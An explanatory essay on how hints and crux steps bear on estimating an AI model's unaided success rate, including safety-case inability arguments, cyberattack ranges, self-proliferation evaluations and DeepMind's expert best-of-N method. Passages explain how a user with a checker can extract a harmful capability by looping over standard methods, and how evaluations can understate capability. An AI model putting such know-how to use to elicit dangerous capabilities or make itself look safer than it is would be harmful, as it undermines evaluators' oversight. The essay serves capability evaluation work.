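# Crux Steps and Revealing Hints: When "It Only Needed One Hint" Means Nearly Solved

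## Crux steps, hints and the claim that a model was nearly there

Some tasks are hard almost entirely because of one step. Solvers usually get nowhere without that step and finish once they have it, so a hint that supplies it can turn near-certain failure into easy success. Teachers see this with pupils, and researchers see it with AI models. People usually conclude that the solver "only needed one hint" and so was nearly there. Of two small examples, one supports that conclusion and the other counts against it.

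A safe whose combination is three numbers from 0 to 99 has a million possible combinations. If someone reads out the right one, a bystander can open the door within seconds, even though the bystander was never close to opening it alone.

Suppose a contestant is stuck on a competition problem about whole numbers, and a coach says "try induction", which means proving a statement for the number 1 and then showing that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. The contestant then solves the problem. The hint may have made little difference, because induction is among the first things any trained contestant tries on such a problem, and this one might well have tried it ten minutes later anyway.

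In both stories, the solver fails, gets a few words of help, and then succeeds. The stories differ in how likely the solver was to come up with the hint alone, and we can learn almost nothing about that from the successful run.

### Crux steps

The *crux step* of a task is the step that carries most of its difficulty, so a solver who has it usually finishes. The concept is old. In *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Polya divided problem-solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back, and he considered coming up with the idea of the plan the main achievement. That idea may emerge slowly or arrive suddenly after a long stretch of failure.

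People who train language models now look for crux steps so they can write hints for problems that a model cannot yet solve. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) prompts a model to work out the likely solution path and state its one non-obvious insight in a very short sentence. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) cuts a worked solution into pieces and has a stronger model score each piece for novelty, difficulty and how much the later reasoning depends on it.

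Plenty of hard problems have no crux step, though. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) took four models' written reasoning on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, deleted one step at a time, and had a judge model produce an answer from what remained. At every difficulty level, more than 90% of the steps could be deleted without changing the answer. The few indispensable steps appeared at intermediate levels and did not cluster at the hardest one. The test is rough, because an insight will look dispensable if a later line repeats it. It also measures how much a reader needs a step, not how hard the step was to find. Still, the result is some reason to think that whether a problem has a crux step is separate from how difficult it is.

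### Revealing hints and general hints

A *hint* is any outside information or choice supplied before or during an attempt. Pointing to the right place to look counts, and so does picking the most promising of several drafts. A *revealing hint* gives all or most of the crux step, as the safe's combination does. A *general hint* names a widely used method and adds nothing specific to the task.

Polya's advice to teachers relies on the same distinction. He says a good hint indicates a step that "could have occurred to the student himself". His running example is finding the diagonal of a room from its length, width and height. He considers "Do you know a related problem?" a good question for a student who is stuck, and "Could you apply the theorem of Pythagoras?" a bad one. AMS's *How to Solve it (Part III)* (2014), a post on the American Mathematical Society's blog for graduate students, gives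 his reasons. The Pythagoras question gives away the key idea to a student who is close to the solution, and a student who is far from it may not see how the question relates to the problem.

The Pythagoras question also shows that a hint's wording does not settle which sort of hint it is. Like "try induction", it only names a famous tool. Polya objects to it because, on this problem, thinking of the tool is most of the work. Whether naming a method gives away the solution depends on how many methods the solver finds plausible and how soon the solver would have reached that one.

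A simulated business task from November 2026 gives a clear case of a revealing hint. *Memphis* (2026) modelled its task on a real attempt by an AI agent called Seb, and it scores other agents by lamps made per trial. The hint consists of things Seb had to discover: where to buy parts, who can wire them, and that phone stands work well but are scarce. With the hint, the mean score of an agent called Sol rose from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps. The hint mattered most for the stands. Without it, Sol turned down folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part rather than with its budget. Sol's score with the hint shows that it is good at making lamps once it has this information, but finding the information was a large part of the task.

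### Rates, gaps and checkers

Three probabilities distinguish these cases. The *unaided success rate*, p, is the chance that one attempt succeeds without a hint, and the *hinted success rate*, h, is the chance that one attempt succeeds with a given hint. The *crux-finding rate*, q, is the chance that the solver reaches the crux step by itself in one attempt. For a task with a single crux step, p is roughly q times h. A run with a revealing hint measures h but not q. For the safe, h is close to 1 and q is one in a million.

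The *gap* is how far p lies below h. It is better measured by the average number of unaided attempts needed for one success, 1 divided by p, than by subtracting p from h. If h is 100%, solvers with a p of 1% and a p of one in a million both fall about 99 or 100 points short, but the first needs around a hundred attempts and the second a million. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that when p is tiny, measuring this number takes too many attempts to be practical. That is why evaluators turn to hints.

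How much a gap matters also depends on whether the solver has a *checker*, a reliable way to tell a correct solution from a wrong one. The safe's handle is a perfect checker. At ten seconds a try, a person working without stopping would need nearly four months to go through all million combinations, while a machine that tried a thousand a second would finish in 17 minutes. Without a checker, a solver that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has no reliable way to pick out the right answer from the 99 wrong ones.

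### One crux step or many hard steps

Some failing solvers are missing more than one thing. Suppose two tasks have five steps each, and the solver must get all five right in order. The rates below are invented.

| | Task A: one crux step | Task B: five moderately hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 95% | 40% |
| Step 2 | 95% | 40% |
| Step 3 | 1.26% | 40% |
| Step 4 | 95% | 40% |
| Step 5 | 95% | 40% |
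| Whole task, no hint | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Whole task, step 3 supplied | 81% | 2.6% |
| Attempts per success, no hint | about 100 | about 100 |
| Attempts per success, step 3 supplied | about 1.2 | about 39 |

Without help, the solver is equally far from solving either task. After one hint, task A looks nearly solved and task B looks hopeless, so judging by the hinted runs would wrongly rank task A as much closer to being solved. Supplying a step multiplies the success rate by 1 divided by the solver's own chance of completing that step, which is about 79 for the crux step and 2.5 for a step of task B. The large jump in task A therefore shows how seldom the solver found step 3 on its own.

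The tasks also respond differently to general improvement. If the solver's odds double at every step, the chance of solving task B rises to about 6%, while task A reaches only about 2%. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that slight improvements in an agent's error rate can produce dramatic gains on long tasks. Something like this may have happened on a test range that AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, built to simulate a 32-step attack on a company network. As of February 2026, the best single run had completed 22 of the steps. AISI reported that by May a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finishing the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 60% success rate would require getting each one right about 98.4% of the time. At 90% per step, the model would finish about 3% of attempts.

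In real tasks, unlike in the table, solvers skip steps or do them in another order. When Højmark and colleagues multiplied the steps' success rates on ten real agent tasks and graded only the final answer, the product was consistently below the true success rate.

Many real tasks also fall between A and B. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, a report Naskręcki co-wrote with an AI coding tool, examines eleven independent runs by one model on a problem whose official solution has seven steps. One run succeeded. The report identifies the last step, a cancellation by symmetry, as the bottleneck because only the successful run fully found it. But according to the report's step-by-step table, only that run fully found steps three and five either, and the best failed run had half-finished both and missed the cancellation. A hint about the cancellation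 alone would probably not have been enough for any of the ten failed runs to succeed. In the successful run, the model called its answer "our best guess", so without a checker nobody could have told from its tone that it was correct.

### Where the claim does work

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a model solving a problem after one hint. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing static waves around a rotating black hole. He had recently found them himself, in work the model could not see. After five minutes, the model wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial scalings. In a new session, Lupsasca first asked the same question for flat space, which the model answered correctly in about ten minutes. He then repeated the original question, and the model gave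 the full answer after eighteen minutes. Once the symmetry is known, he notes, the results that depend on it follow with fairly modest analysis, which makes finding it the crux step.

"Do an easier case first" is Polya's advice, and a physicist might well start with flat space as a matter of routine, which suggests that the model was close to a solution on its first try. But the person who chose this easier case already knew the answer, and could choose a case with the same symmetry structure. The bigger weakness is that the evidence about p is a single unaided attempt, and a solver that succeeds half the time also fails its first attempt half the time. A dozen more unaided attempts would have revealed more about how close the model was than the warm-up did.

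The claim carries more weight in AI safety, where developers have to argue that a system is safe to release. An *inability argument* aims to show this by establishing that the model cannot do a certain dangerous task. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines this as being unable to do the task even if sufficiently motivated and otherwise unimpeded. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were then relying mainly on such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected them to fade as models crossed successive danger thresholds, and this has partly happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but places them below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

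An inability argument needs more than a failed test. *Safety Cases* (2024) also asks developers to show a "margin of safety", meaning that the model is far from having the dangerous ability, because better prompting, better supporting software or further training can raise a model's performance after release. It suggests measuring the margin by testing component tasks and easier versions of the full task. A task with a hint attached is one such easier version.

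OpenAI did roughly this with two older models, o3 and o4-mini, on a simulated attack against an online retailer. To examine "how much help the model needs", testers gave the models the goal alone, the goal with a rough plan, or the goal with partial solution code. Neither model succeeded with the goal alone or with the plan, and both succeeded fairly reliably with the code. That they failed even with a plan is decent evidence that they were not close to solving the task on their own. Their success with the code is harder to interpret, because the code may already have contained much of the crux step.

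### Two opposite errors

One error is to treat a revealing hint as small because it is short. A safe's combination may be only six digits long, but knowing it removes the difficulty of opening the safe. Similarly, "Look at this function" can replace nearly the whole search in a large codebase. The security company AISLE reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that eight of eight small, cheap models spotted a flaw that Claude Mythos had found. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* replied that AISLE had shown the models which code to look at.

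The opposite error is to dismiss a hinted success when the hint was easy to find. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, defend a "try induction" hint by arguing that any system exploring several methods at once would have assigned an agent to induction. In an inability argument, this error is the more dangerous one because it makes a capable model look safe. Suppose a model fails a harmful task unaided but succeeds 80% of the time after someone names one of fifty standard methods. A tester who records only the unaided failure will report that the model lacks the ability. But a user with a checker and a short script can run the model once with each method and have at least an 80% chance of success.

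## What a success with a hint implies about success without one

To succeed without a hint, a solver has to get the crux step and then do the rest. The user who runs a model once with each of fifty standard methods takes advantage of this.

### Splitting the unaided success rate

In an unaided attempt, the solver either reaches the crux step, with probability q, or does not. Write s1 for its success rate when it has the crux step and s0 for its success rate when it does not. Adding up the two ways of succeeding gives

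p = q·s1 + (1 − q)·s0

The rougher rule that p is about q times h follows if two more conditions hold. First, s0 is close to zero, as it is for the safe. Second, the solver does as well with a crux step it was given as with one it found, so that h equals s1.

A revealing hint fixes q at 1. A tester who repeats the hinted run a thousand times can estimate s1 to within about two percentage points but learns nothing about q, because the solver never has to look for the crux step. Researchers who train models on hinted attempts face the same problem. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two hints for an algebra problem. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a strategy the model could have found alone, while stating that x² − 5x + 6 equals (x − 2)(x − 3) does the critical step for it. Either hint can lead to a correct answer, so the training method also rates a hint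 by whether success with it carries over to the same question without it.

Suppose a solver succeeds in 90% of hinted runs, and s0 is zero. Three very different values of q fit those runs equally well.

| | q = 1/2 | q = 1/1,000 | q = 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted success rate, h | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Unaided success rate, p | 45% | 0.09% | 0.00009% |
| Average attempts per unaided success | 2.2 | about 1,100 | about 1.1 million |
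| Chance that 20 unaided attempts all fail | 0.0006% | 98.2% | 99.998% |
| Unaided attempts worth one hinted attempt | about 4 | about 2,600 | about 2.6 million |

The last row gives the number of unaided attempts that have the same chance of at least one success as a single hinted attempt. It follows from a formula in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes a training method that adds hinted attempts when all the unaided ones fail. With K unaided attempts and G hinted ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K × (1 − h)^G. A report that a model solved a task "within eleven attempts" can therefore mislead. If ten of those attempts were unaided, one was hinted and q is 1/1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 90%, but the ten unaided attempts alone would have had a chance of about 0.9%.

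### What a run of failures rules out

One remedy is to run the solver without the hint. Suppose it fails all twenty attempts. A solver with a q of 1/2 would do that about six times in a million, so the tester can drop that possibility. The other two solvers would fail all twenty almost every time, so these failures barely help to tell them apart.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when none of the first few patients in a trial has a bad reaction. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit: after n attempts with no event, the 95% limit on the event's rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 20 this is about 14%, and any lower rate is also consistent with 20 such attempts. A common approximation to the limit is 3/n. Lowering the limit to 0.09% would take about 3,300 straight failures, and lowering it to 0.00009% would take about 3.3 million.

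Short runs without an event mislead people in practice. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) sampled models' answers to prompts from a safety test, where the rare event is an unsafe answer. For a Qwen model, 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe answer in five samples. With 150 samples each, 790 of those prompts (16%) produced at least one unsafe answer. For a Gemma model, the share was 3.8%.

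Even a much longer run of failures doesn't rule out a small p. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) is an article by Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check and nearly impossible to guess. After running GPT-5 on every problem 32 times, Epoch AI drew ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each of them 100 more times. It never succeeded. With 132 failures on each problem, the 95% limit on p is about 2.2%, but p could be far lower. A footnote to the article gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. In that case p is 1/1,024, and the model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of a single success.

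### A lower limit from guessing

Testers can sometimes find a lower bound on q without running any tests. If the solver would list the hint among M candidates anyway, and has no reason to prefer one over another, it picks the right one at least once in M attempts on average. So q is at least 1/M, and p is at least h/M. Suppose a coach tells a geometry student to reflect a point in a line, which is one of twelve standard constructions the student knows that might apply. If h is 90%, the student's p is at least 7.5%.

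The same argument works for hints measured in bits. A k-bit hint answers k yes-or-no questions, and a solver that guesses each answer by tossing a coin gets them all right with probability 2^−k. An expert who answers ten such questions can therefore make the solver at most 1,024 times as likely to succeed as it would be if it tossed coins for the answers. The safe's combination is about 20 bits, which gives the same one-in-a-million limit as before.

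Cryptographers use a formal version of this to work out how much harm a leak can do. A secret has n bits of unpredictability if no attacker below a certain size can guess it with probability greater than 2^−n. *Quantum Computational Unpredictability Entropy and Quantum Leakage Resilience* (2025) includes the rule that leaking ℓ bits lowers the unpredictability by at most ℓ bits. The proof takes any attacker that uses the leaked bits and gives it random bits instead. The random bits match the leak with probability 2^−ℓ, so the new attacker's chance of success is at least 2^−ℓ times the original attacker's.

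The limit holds only for a solver that guesses. A student who never thinks of reflections has a q of zero on that problem, whatever the length of the list. With an AI model, a user can add the guessing in a few lines of code, so h/M is a fair estimate of what the model and a patient user can do together. The limit also requires a list of possible hints. Some tasks supply one, as when a user points a model at each function of a program in turn. For the key idea of a new proof there is usually no list, and the guessing argument then gives a number too small to be useful.

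### How a checker turns a low rate into a budget

If a solver makes k independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a thousand attempts, that chance is about 63% if p is 1/1,000 and about 0.1% if p is 1/1,000,000. Reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, which is 3,000 for the larger p and 3 million for the smaller. If an attempt costs a dollar, a small company can afford $3,000, but $3 million is a serious investment.

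All this assumes that someone can recognise a success. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compared a perfect checker with three ways of choosing an answer without one: taking the most common answer (majority voting), taking the answer that a scoring model rates highest, and combining the two. As the number of samples grew, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples rose past 95%, but the share that the three methods got right stopped improving at around 100 samples. After that point, the model kept producing rare correct answers that the methods failed to pick out. An answer that turns up once in a hundred samples will almost never be the most common one, so majority voting will almost always miss it.

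The lower the unaided success rate p, the more accurate a checker has to be for extra attempts to be useful. If a checker accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones, then with a p of 1/1,000, about one accepted solution in eleven is correct, and a person can reasonably look through eleven. With a p of 1/1,000,000, only about one in ten thousand is correct.

A hinted success on a task with a good checker leaves open how small q is and how many attempts the solver or its user can pay for. "Nearly there" could reasonably describe a model with a p of 1/1,000 on a software task with automatic tests, but it would be a strange description of the same model with the same p on a medical diagnosis that nobody can confirm for a year.

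### Why the length of a hint is the wrong measure

How much a hint helps depends on how likely the solver was to come up with its content, though people tend to judge help by how much the helper said. A password of ten random letters and digits takes two seconds to read out, but it is one of about 8 × 10^17 possibilities, so it carries nearly 60 bits of information. A coach can talk for five minutes about reading the question carefully, trying small cases and checking the final answer without suggesting anything a trained contestant would not have done anyway. Even two passwords of the same length can differ in how much they tell an attacker, who will try a dictionary word long before a random string.

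Passwords also show that checking can be easy where finding is close to impossible, but factoring is a cleaner example. Someone who wants to split 829,348,951 into two prime factors by hand would have to try one prime after another. If they are told that one factor is 7,919, they need only a single division, which gives 104,729 and also proves that the hint was right. A computer can search through numbers of this size instantly. When both primes have 300 digits, dividing by a known factor is still easy, but there are far too many candidates to try, and no published method would find the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

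Cryptographers use *trapdoor functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret, the trapdoor. Reversing one is the extreme case of a crux step. The success rate is 100% for someone who knows the secret and as close to zero as the designers can make it for everyone else, even though anyone can check a proposed answer at once. A schoolchild given one factor of a 600-digit number can find the other by long division, which is no evidence that the child could have factored the number without the hint. Nobody has proved that trapdoor functions exist, but much of the internet's security depends on the assumption that they do.

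Solvers can reason towards most crux steps in mathematics or programming, notice partial progress and learn from similar problems, so these steps are unlike random secrets.

### A failure with the hint says more than a success

The formula for p has very different implications for the two outcomes of a hinted run. Suppose the hint is harmless, meaning that having the crux step never makes a solver worse off, so s1 is at least as large as s0. Then p cannot exceed s1, because it is an average of s0 and s1. If the solver fails even with the crux step, p has an upper limit.

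If the solver succeeds with the hint, that puts no useful limit on p. An h of 90% is compatible with a p of 80% or of one in a billion. The success does show that there is no second obstacle after the crux step. A tester who had thought it equally likely that the solver could do the rest 90% of the time or not at all would have expected an s1 of 45%. A convincing set of hinted successes doubles that estimate, and with it the estimate of p. But a factor of two hardly matters if the tester's uncertainty about q spans six orders of magnitude.

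Twenty failures with the hint give a 95% upper limit of 14% on p, the same as twenty failures without it. The hinted failures are still stronger evidence of inability, because their limit does not depend on q. Better prompts, more brainstorming attempts or a user who already knows the trick can raise the crux-finding rate, but they cannot raise the success rate of a single attempt above s1 as long as the model's ability to do the rest stays the same.

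Hinted failures put a much tighter limit on the chance of unaided success when a task has several necessary steps, because the limits for the steps multiply. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a published evaluation in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all their unguided runs on a four-stage task. The testers had also started each model ten times at the beginning of every stage, with the earlier stages already complete. Forty failures of the whole task would limit the chance of success to about 8.8% at 97.5% confidence, while ten failures at each of the four stages limit it to about 1 in 16,600 for one complete attempt, if the stages are the only way through and the prepared starting points are fair.

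How many attempts such a limit can cover depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count every try at a single stage as one attempt and ask how many the model could make before its risk of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is 185 if a failure sends the model back to the beginning, but 10 if the model keeps every stage it has passed, because the four successes it needs no longer have to come in a row. The same forty failures therefore support a fairly comfortable safety claim if the agent has to start over, but almost none if it can keep its progress.

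### When being told is different from finding

Both halves of the asymmetry depend on a solver using a crux step from a hint as it would use one it found itself. There are reasons to doubt this in each direction.

A step given as a hint can help a student more than the same step found alone. When a coach says "try induction", the student also learns that their other ideas are not worth pursuing. A student who thinks of induction alone may treat it as one idea among many and give up on it after five minutes. In that case h is higher than s1, and multiplying q by h overstates p.

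A supplied step can also be worse. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took mathematics problems that a model had solved at most once in eight tries and started its reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On the problems that all ten models found too hard, no model solved more than 9.2%. About 19% of the borrowed passages already contained the correct answer, but models often rejected it and went off in a wrong direction. Guidance from the model whose solutions they had learned from did not help either. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may use help better. But a tester who treated the borrowed reasoning as a revealing hint would have concluded that s1 was tiny, when part of the problem was that the models did not use the reasoning they were given.

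Added text can also do harm. In a second test, Li and Goyal inserted reasoning about a different question into the models' work on problems that each of the fifteen models had solved in all eight attempts. The average success rate fell to 74.9%. The model with the best mathematics scores recovered only a third of the time, while one of the smaller models recovered 98.4% of the time. A failure with a hint supports an upper limit on p only after the tester has shown that the solver can use a hint in that form, for example by checking whether the same kind of hint raises its success rate on easier tasks.

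### Other routes to a solution

The upper limit also fails if the hint leads the solver away from a better route. Suppose a problem has two solutions. The standard one needs machinery that the model handles badly, so it fails all twenty times when the hint points there. The other starts from an odd observation that the model makes once in fifty unaided attempts, and from there it finishes 90% of the time. Its unaided success rate p is therefore 1.8%, but with more hinted failures on the standard route, the apparent upper limit on p would fall below that.

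Models can also solve real tasks by routes the task's author did not foresee. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem from the benchmark's hardest tier that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know the preprint existed. A hint giving the author's key idea would have tested the model on a route it did not need. Other routes also explain why Højmark and colleagues underestimated success rates when they multiplied the success rates of single steps.

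When several insights could each lead to a solution, the formula needs a term for each, and s0 is the combined success rate of all the routes the hint leaves out. A careful tester therefore tries hints for more than one solution and does not conclude much from a failure on the only route the task's author thought of.

### Attempts that share a blind spot

The budget calculation multiplies the chances of failure for separate attempts, which is sound if each attempt starts afresh and has the same p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse. For each problem, the chance of success within k attempts followed 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average over all the problems grew much more slowly, because a minority had extremely low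 success rates, some too low to measure with the number of samples available.

It is therefore risky to estimate p from similar tasks. Suppose a model solves one attempt in a thousand across a large collection of problems. If every problem has a p of 1/1,000, a thousand attempts at a new one have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The average would be the same if the model always solved one problem in a thousand and never solved the others, but then the chance would be 0.1%, however many attempts it made.

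There is plenty of evidence that models get stuck in the same places. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models repeated one error over many attempts when a question contained particular values, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found 16 failure patterns among 34 partly correct programs for one problem, but most of the failures came from the same underlying mistake of relying on general rules of thumb when the problem required reasoning about the structure of the input. Three of the eleven runs that Naskręcki examined ended in numerical guesses, all too high by between 6.4% and 6.8%. Twenty failures of this kind are therefore mostly repeats of one idea.

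On FrontierMath, a second run of GPT-5 added 5.4 percentage points to the share of problems solved at least once, while going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Switching to other models helped less than one might hope, since 140 of the 165 problems that any model had solved were solved in at least two of the six groups of runs that Epoch AI pooled. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that nothing else had and was the only model that could search the web. New information helped solve some problems that more attempts had not, which is also how a revealing hint works.

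A shared cause can have the opposite effect on tasks with several steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which one hidden factor decides whether every step in a series of attempts succeeds. If that factor is favourable 10% of the time, two steps tested separately will each succeed 10% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives an estimate of 1% for the task. The true rate is 10%, so multiplying the rates can make a model look safer than it is.

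### Predicting solvability from the information needed

If one cannot learn q from hinted runs, one might try to calculate in advance how hard a solution is to find. *The Agent Capability Problem* (Lutati, 2025) treats problem-solving as collecting information. A task needs a certain number of bits, and each action yields some bits and uses some resources. Dividing the bits needed by the bits gained per unit of resources predicts the total resources required, which the agent can compare with its budget.

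Lutati proves that the true expected cost is never below this prediction. If no action is expected to yield more than the first, then the expected total after n actions is at most n times the first yield, and the agent cannot finish until the total reaches the amount needed. The paper also proves an upper limit, which depends on the smallest expected yield. If later actions yield a tenth as much as the first, this limit is at least ten times the prediction.

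The assumption that yields never rise does not hold for most tasks with a crux step, though it is natural for a search that narrows steadily. Suppose a proof needs 20 bits. Fifty lines of exploration yield 0.01 bits each, and then one insight yields the other 19.5. The work takes 51 actions, but the formula, based on the first yield, gives a minimum of 2,000. Correcting the prediction would require knowing beforehand how likely the next idea is to be the insight, which is again the crux-finding rate.

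A separate problem is that Lutati's definition of the information needed measures the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen candidate is a solution. For the safe, that uncertainty is almost zero because a random combination is nearly certain to be wrong. The definition therefore gives about 0.00002 bits, while picking out the right combination takes about 20 bits. The paper correctly states that rarer solutions need more information, but its formula gives less. Its suggested procedure for estimating costs instead uses the uncertainty about which candidate is right, which does grow as solutions become rarer.

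The experiments do not test the hard cases. One asked a language model to find the slope of a line from noisy measurements. The other had search programs colour the points of small graphs with three colours so that no two connected points matched. The predicted minimum number of steps held on all 750 graphs, but in the results the paper lists, it always equals the number of points in the graph (8, 10, 12 or 15). A program that colours one point at a time can never finish in fewer steps, so the prediction could not have failed.

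## Putting a number on expert help: the expert best-of-N method

Bits are easy to count when a hint comes from a known list, like a safe's combinations, but an expert helping with a practical task rarely has such a list. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure help on such tasks in bits. The expert may help an AI agent only by choosing among steps that the agent's own model has written, and each choice counts as some number of bits of help. According to *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, an open-source version of ten of the tasks, the purpose is to distinguish agents that are close to having a capability from those that are far from it. The ten tasks concern self-proliferation, an agent's ability to set up copies of itself on other machines and obtain the resources to keep them running. They include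 creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing a language model on a server.

### From a choice to a success rate

Phuong and colleagues use expert help as a fallback. Their testers first give the agent the whole task. If it never succeeds, they divide the task into milestones and run the agent ten times from the start of each. The expert steps in only at milestones where all ten runs fail. From then on, as Højmark and colleagues describe the method, each turn of the agent goes like this:

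1. The model writes N possible continuations, each a candidate for the agent's next message or command. Phuong and colleagues used 16.
2. The testers sort the continuations by the probability the model gives to the whole text, with the most probable first.
3. The expert reads down the list and takes the first continuation that seems likely to make progress.
4. If that continuation is at rank i, the agent pays log2(i(i+1)) bits and carries on from there.

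The number of bits counted for each continuation depends on a guess about where the first useful one will be. Phuong and colleagues give rank i a probability of 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first rank, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 because each equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so in a long sum everything cancels except the opening 1 and a remainder that shrinks towards zero. An outcome with probability P carries −log2 P bits, which here is log2(i(i+1)). Taking the first continuation therefore counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6, the tenth as 6.8 and the sixteenth as 8.1. Højmark and colleagues call this guess reasonable, partly because it spreads the probability more widely than halving it at each rank would. With halving, the sixteenth continuation would count as 16 bits.

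To estimate the unaided success rate, the tester adds up the bits and raises 2 to the negative of that total. If the expert takes ranks 1, 1, 5 and 2 in a four-step run, the total is about 9.5 bits and the estimate is 1 in 720.

Letting the expert choose but not write has an advantage over giving a revealing hint, because every step of a completed run came from the model within 16 tries. A step that the model writes once in 1,000 continuations has only a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16, so a completed run is fairly strong evidence that the route the agent took contains no step that rare. If the tester supplies the crux step, a completed run doesn't show how rarely the model would write that step itself.

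### Thirty bits for no help

Suppose an agent has thirty routine steps to complete, such as opening a file or running a command, and its top continuation is fine every time. The expert picks the top continuation at all thirty steps, so a script that always did the same would have produced the same run without an expert. The method still counts 30 bits of help, which converts to an unaided success rate of about one in a billion.

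Højmark and colleagues tested a small version of this. In "double then double", the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on, for eight submissions. GPT-3.5 solved the task in 96 of 100 ordinary runs, but the expert method estimated its success rate at 0.4%, which matches eight first choices at 1 bit each, or 1 in 256.

Højmark and colleagues also use the effect to argue that no formula can turn these bit counts into reliable success rates. Adding a trivial step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug, raises its bit count by at least one but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough such steps, the easy task has the same bit count as a hard one, although the agent nearly always solves the easy task and almost never solves the hard one. The researchers think a different prior might ease the problem slightly but would not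 remove it.

The argument depends on every step adding bits to the total. To work out how many bits a step should add, they compare the method with *importance sampling*, a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event. It draws samples from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then multiplies each result by p(x)/q(x), the sample's probability in the real distribution divided by its probability in the altered one. An expert who picks only useful continuations is sampling from an altered distribution of this kind. If a share f of the model's continuations is useful, the expert makes each useful one about 1/f times as common, so the factor should be about f and the step should add about −log2 f bits. When almost every continuation is useful, the factor should be close to 1 and the step should add almost no bits. The expert method's factor is never above 1/2, so it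 adds at least one bit even then.

The table compares the two charges in the median run for a list of 16, assuming that a continuation's rank is unrelated to whether it is useful.

| Share of continuations that are useful | Correct charge | Charge in the median run | Chance that none of 16 is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0% |
| 1 in 4 | 2 bits | 3.6 bits | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 5.8 bits | 19% |
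| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | none, as the list has no useful entry | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | none, as the list has no useful entry | 98% |

The method counts too many bits for moderately hard steps because i(i+1) grows roughly with the square of the rank i. Occasionally a useful continuation for a hard step lands at rank 1 and counts as only one bit. Over thousands of runs, these lucky cases would bring the average estimate for one hard step close to the true rate, but an expert who has time for three runs will usually see none of them. Nothing offsets the error on easy steps, since each one halves the estimate in every run and a long task has many of them.

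### When the crux step is not on the list

The bottom rows of the table describe a crux step. Suppose the model writes the decisive idea once in 1,000 continuations. Ten samples will miss it 99% of the time, so the expert has nothing to choose and the method can't measure the help needed. In the other 1% of cases, the idea is ranked tenth or better, so choosing it counts as at most 6.8 bits of help, when a 1-in-1,000 step should count as 10.

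A longer list would help only with far more work. To have a 95% chance of including the idea, the list would need about 3,000 continuations, which would take an expert fifty hours to read at a minute each. If the idea then turned up at rank 1,000, the method would count the expert's help as almost 20 bits, equivalent to a one-in-a-million chance, even though the model produces the idea once in a thousand tries. Such a low rank is likely because the list is sorted by the probability of the whole text, and each additional word lowers that probability. An unfamiliar idea that takes a paragraph to explain will therefore tend to rank below short, ordinary continuations.

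Højmark and colleagues don't describe what the expert should do when nothing on the list is useful. In their own tests, a run failed if it used up its 30 messages or submitted a wrong answer. They left failed runs out of the average because a success rate of zero would mean infinitely many bits, but this raises the estimated success rate. For example, if two of three runs get stuck at the crux step and the third gets lucky, the average includes only the third.

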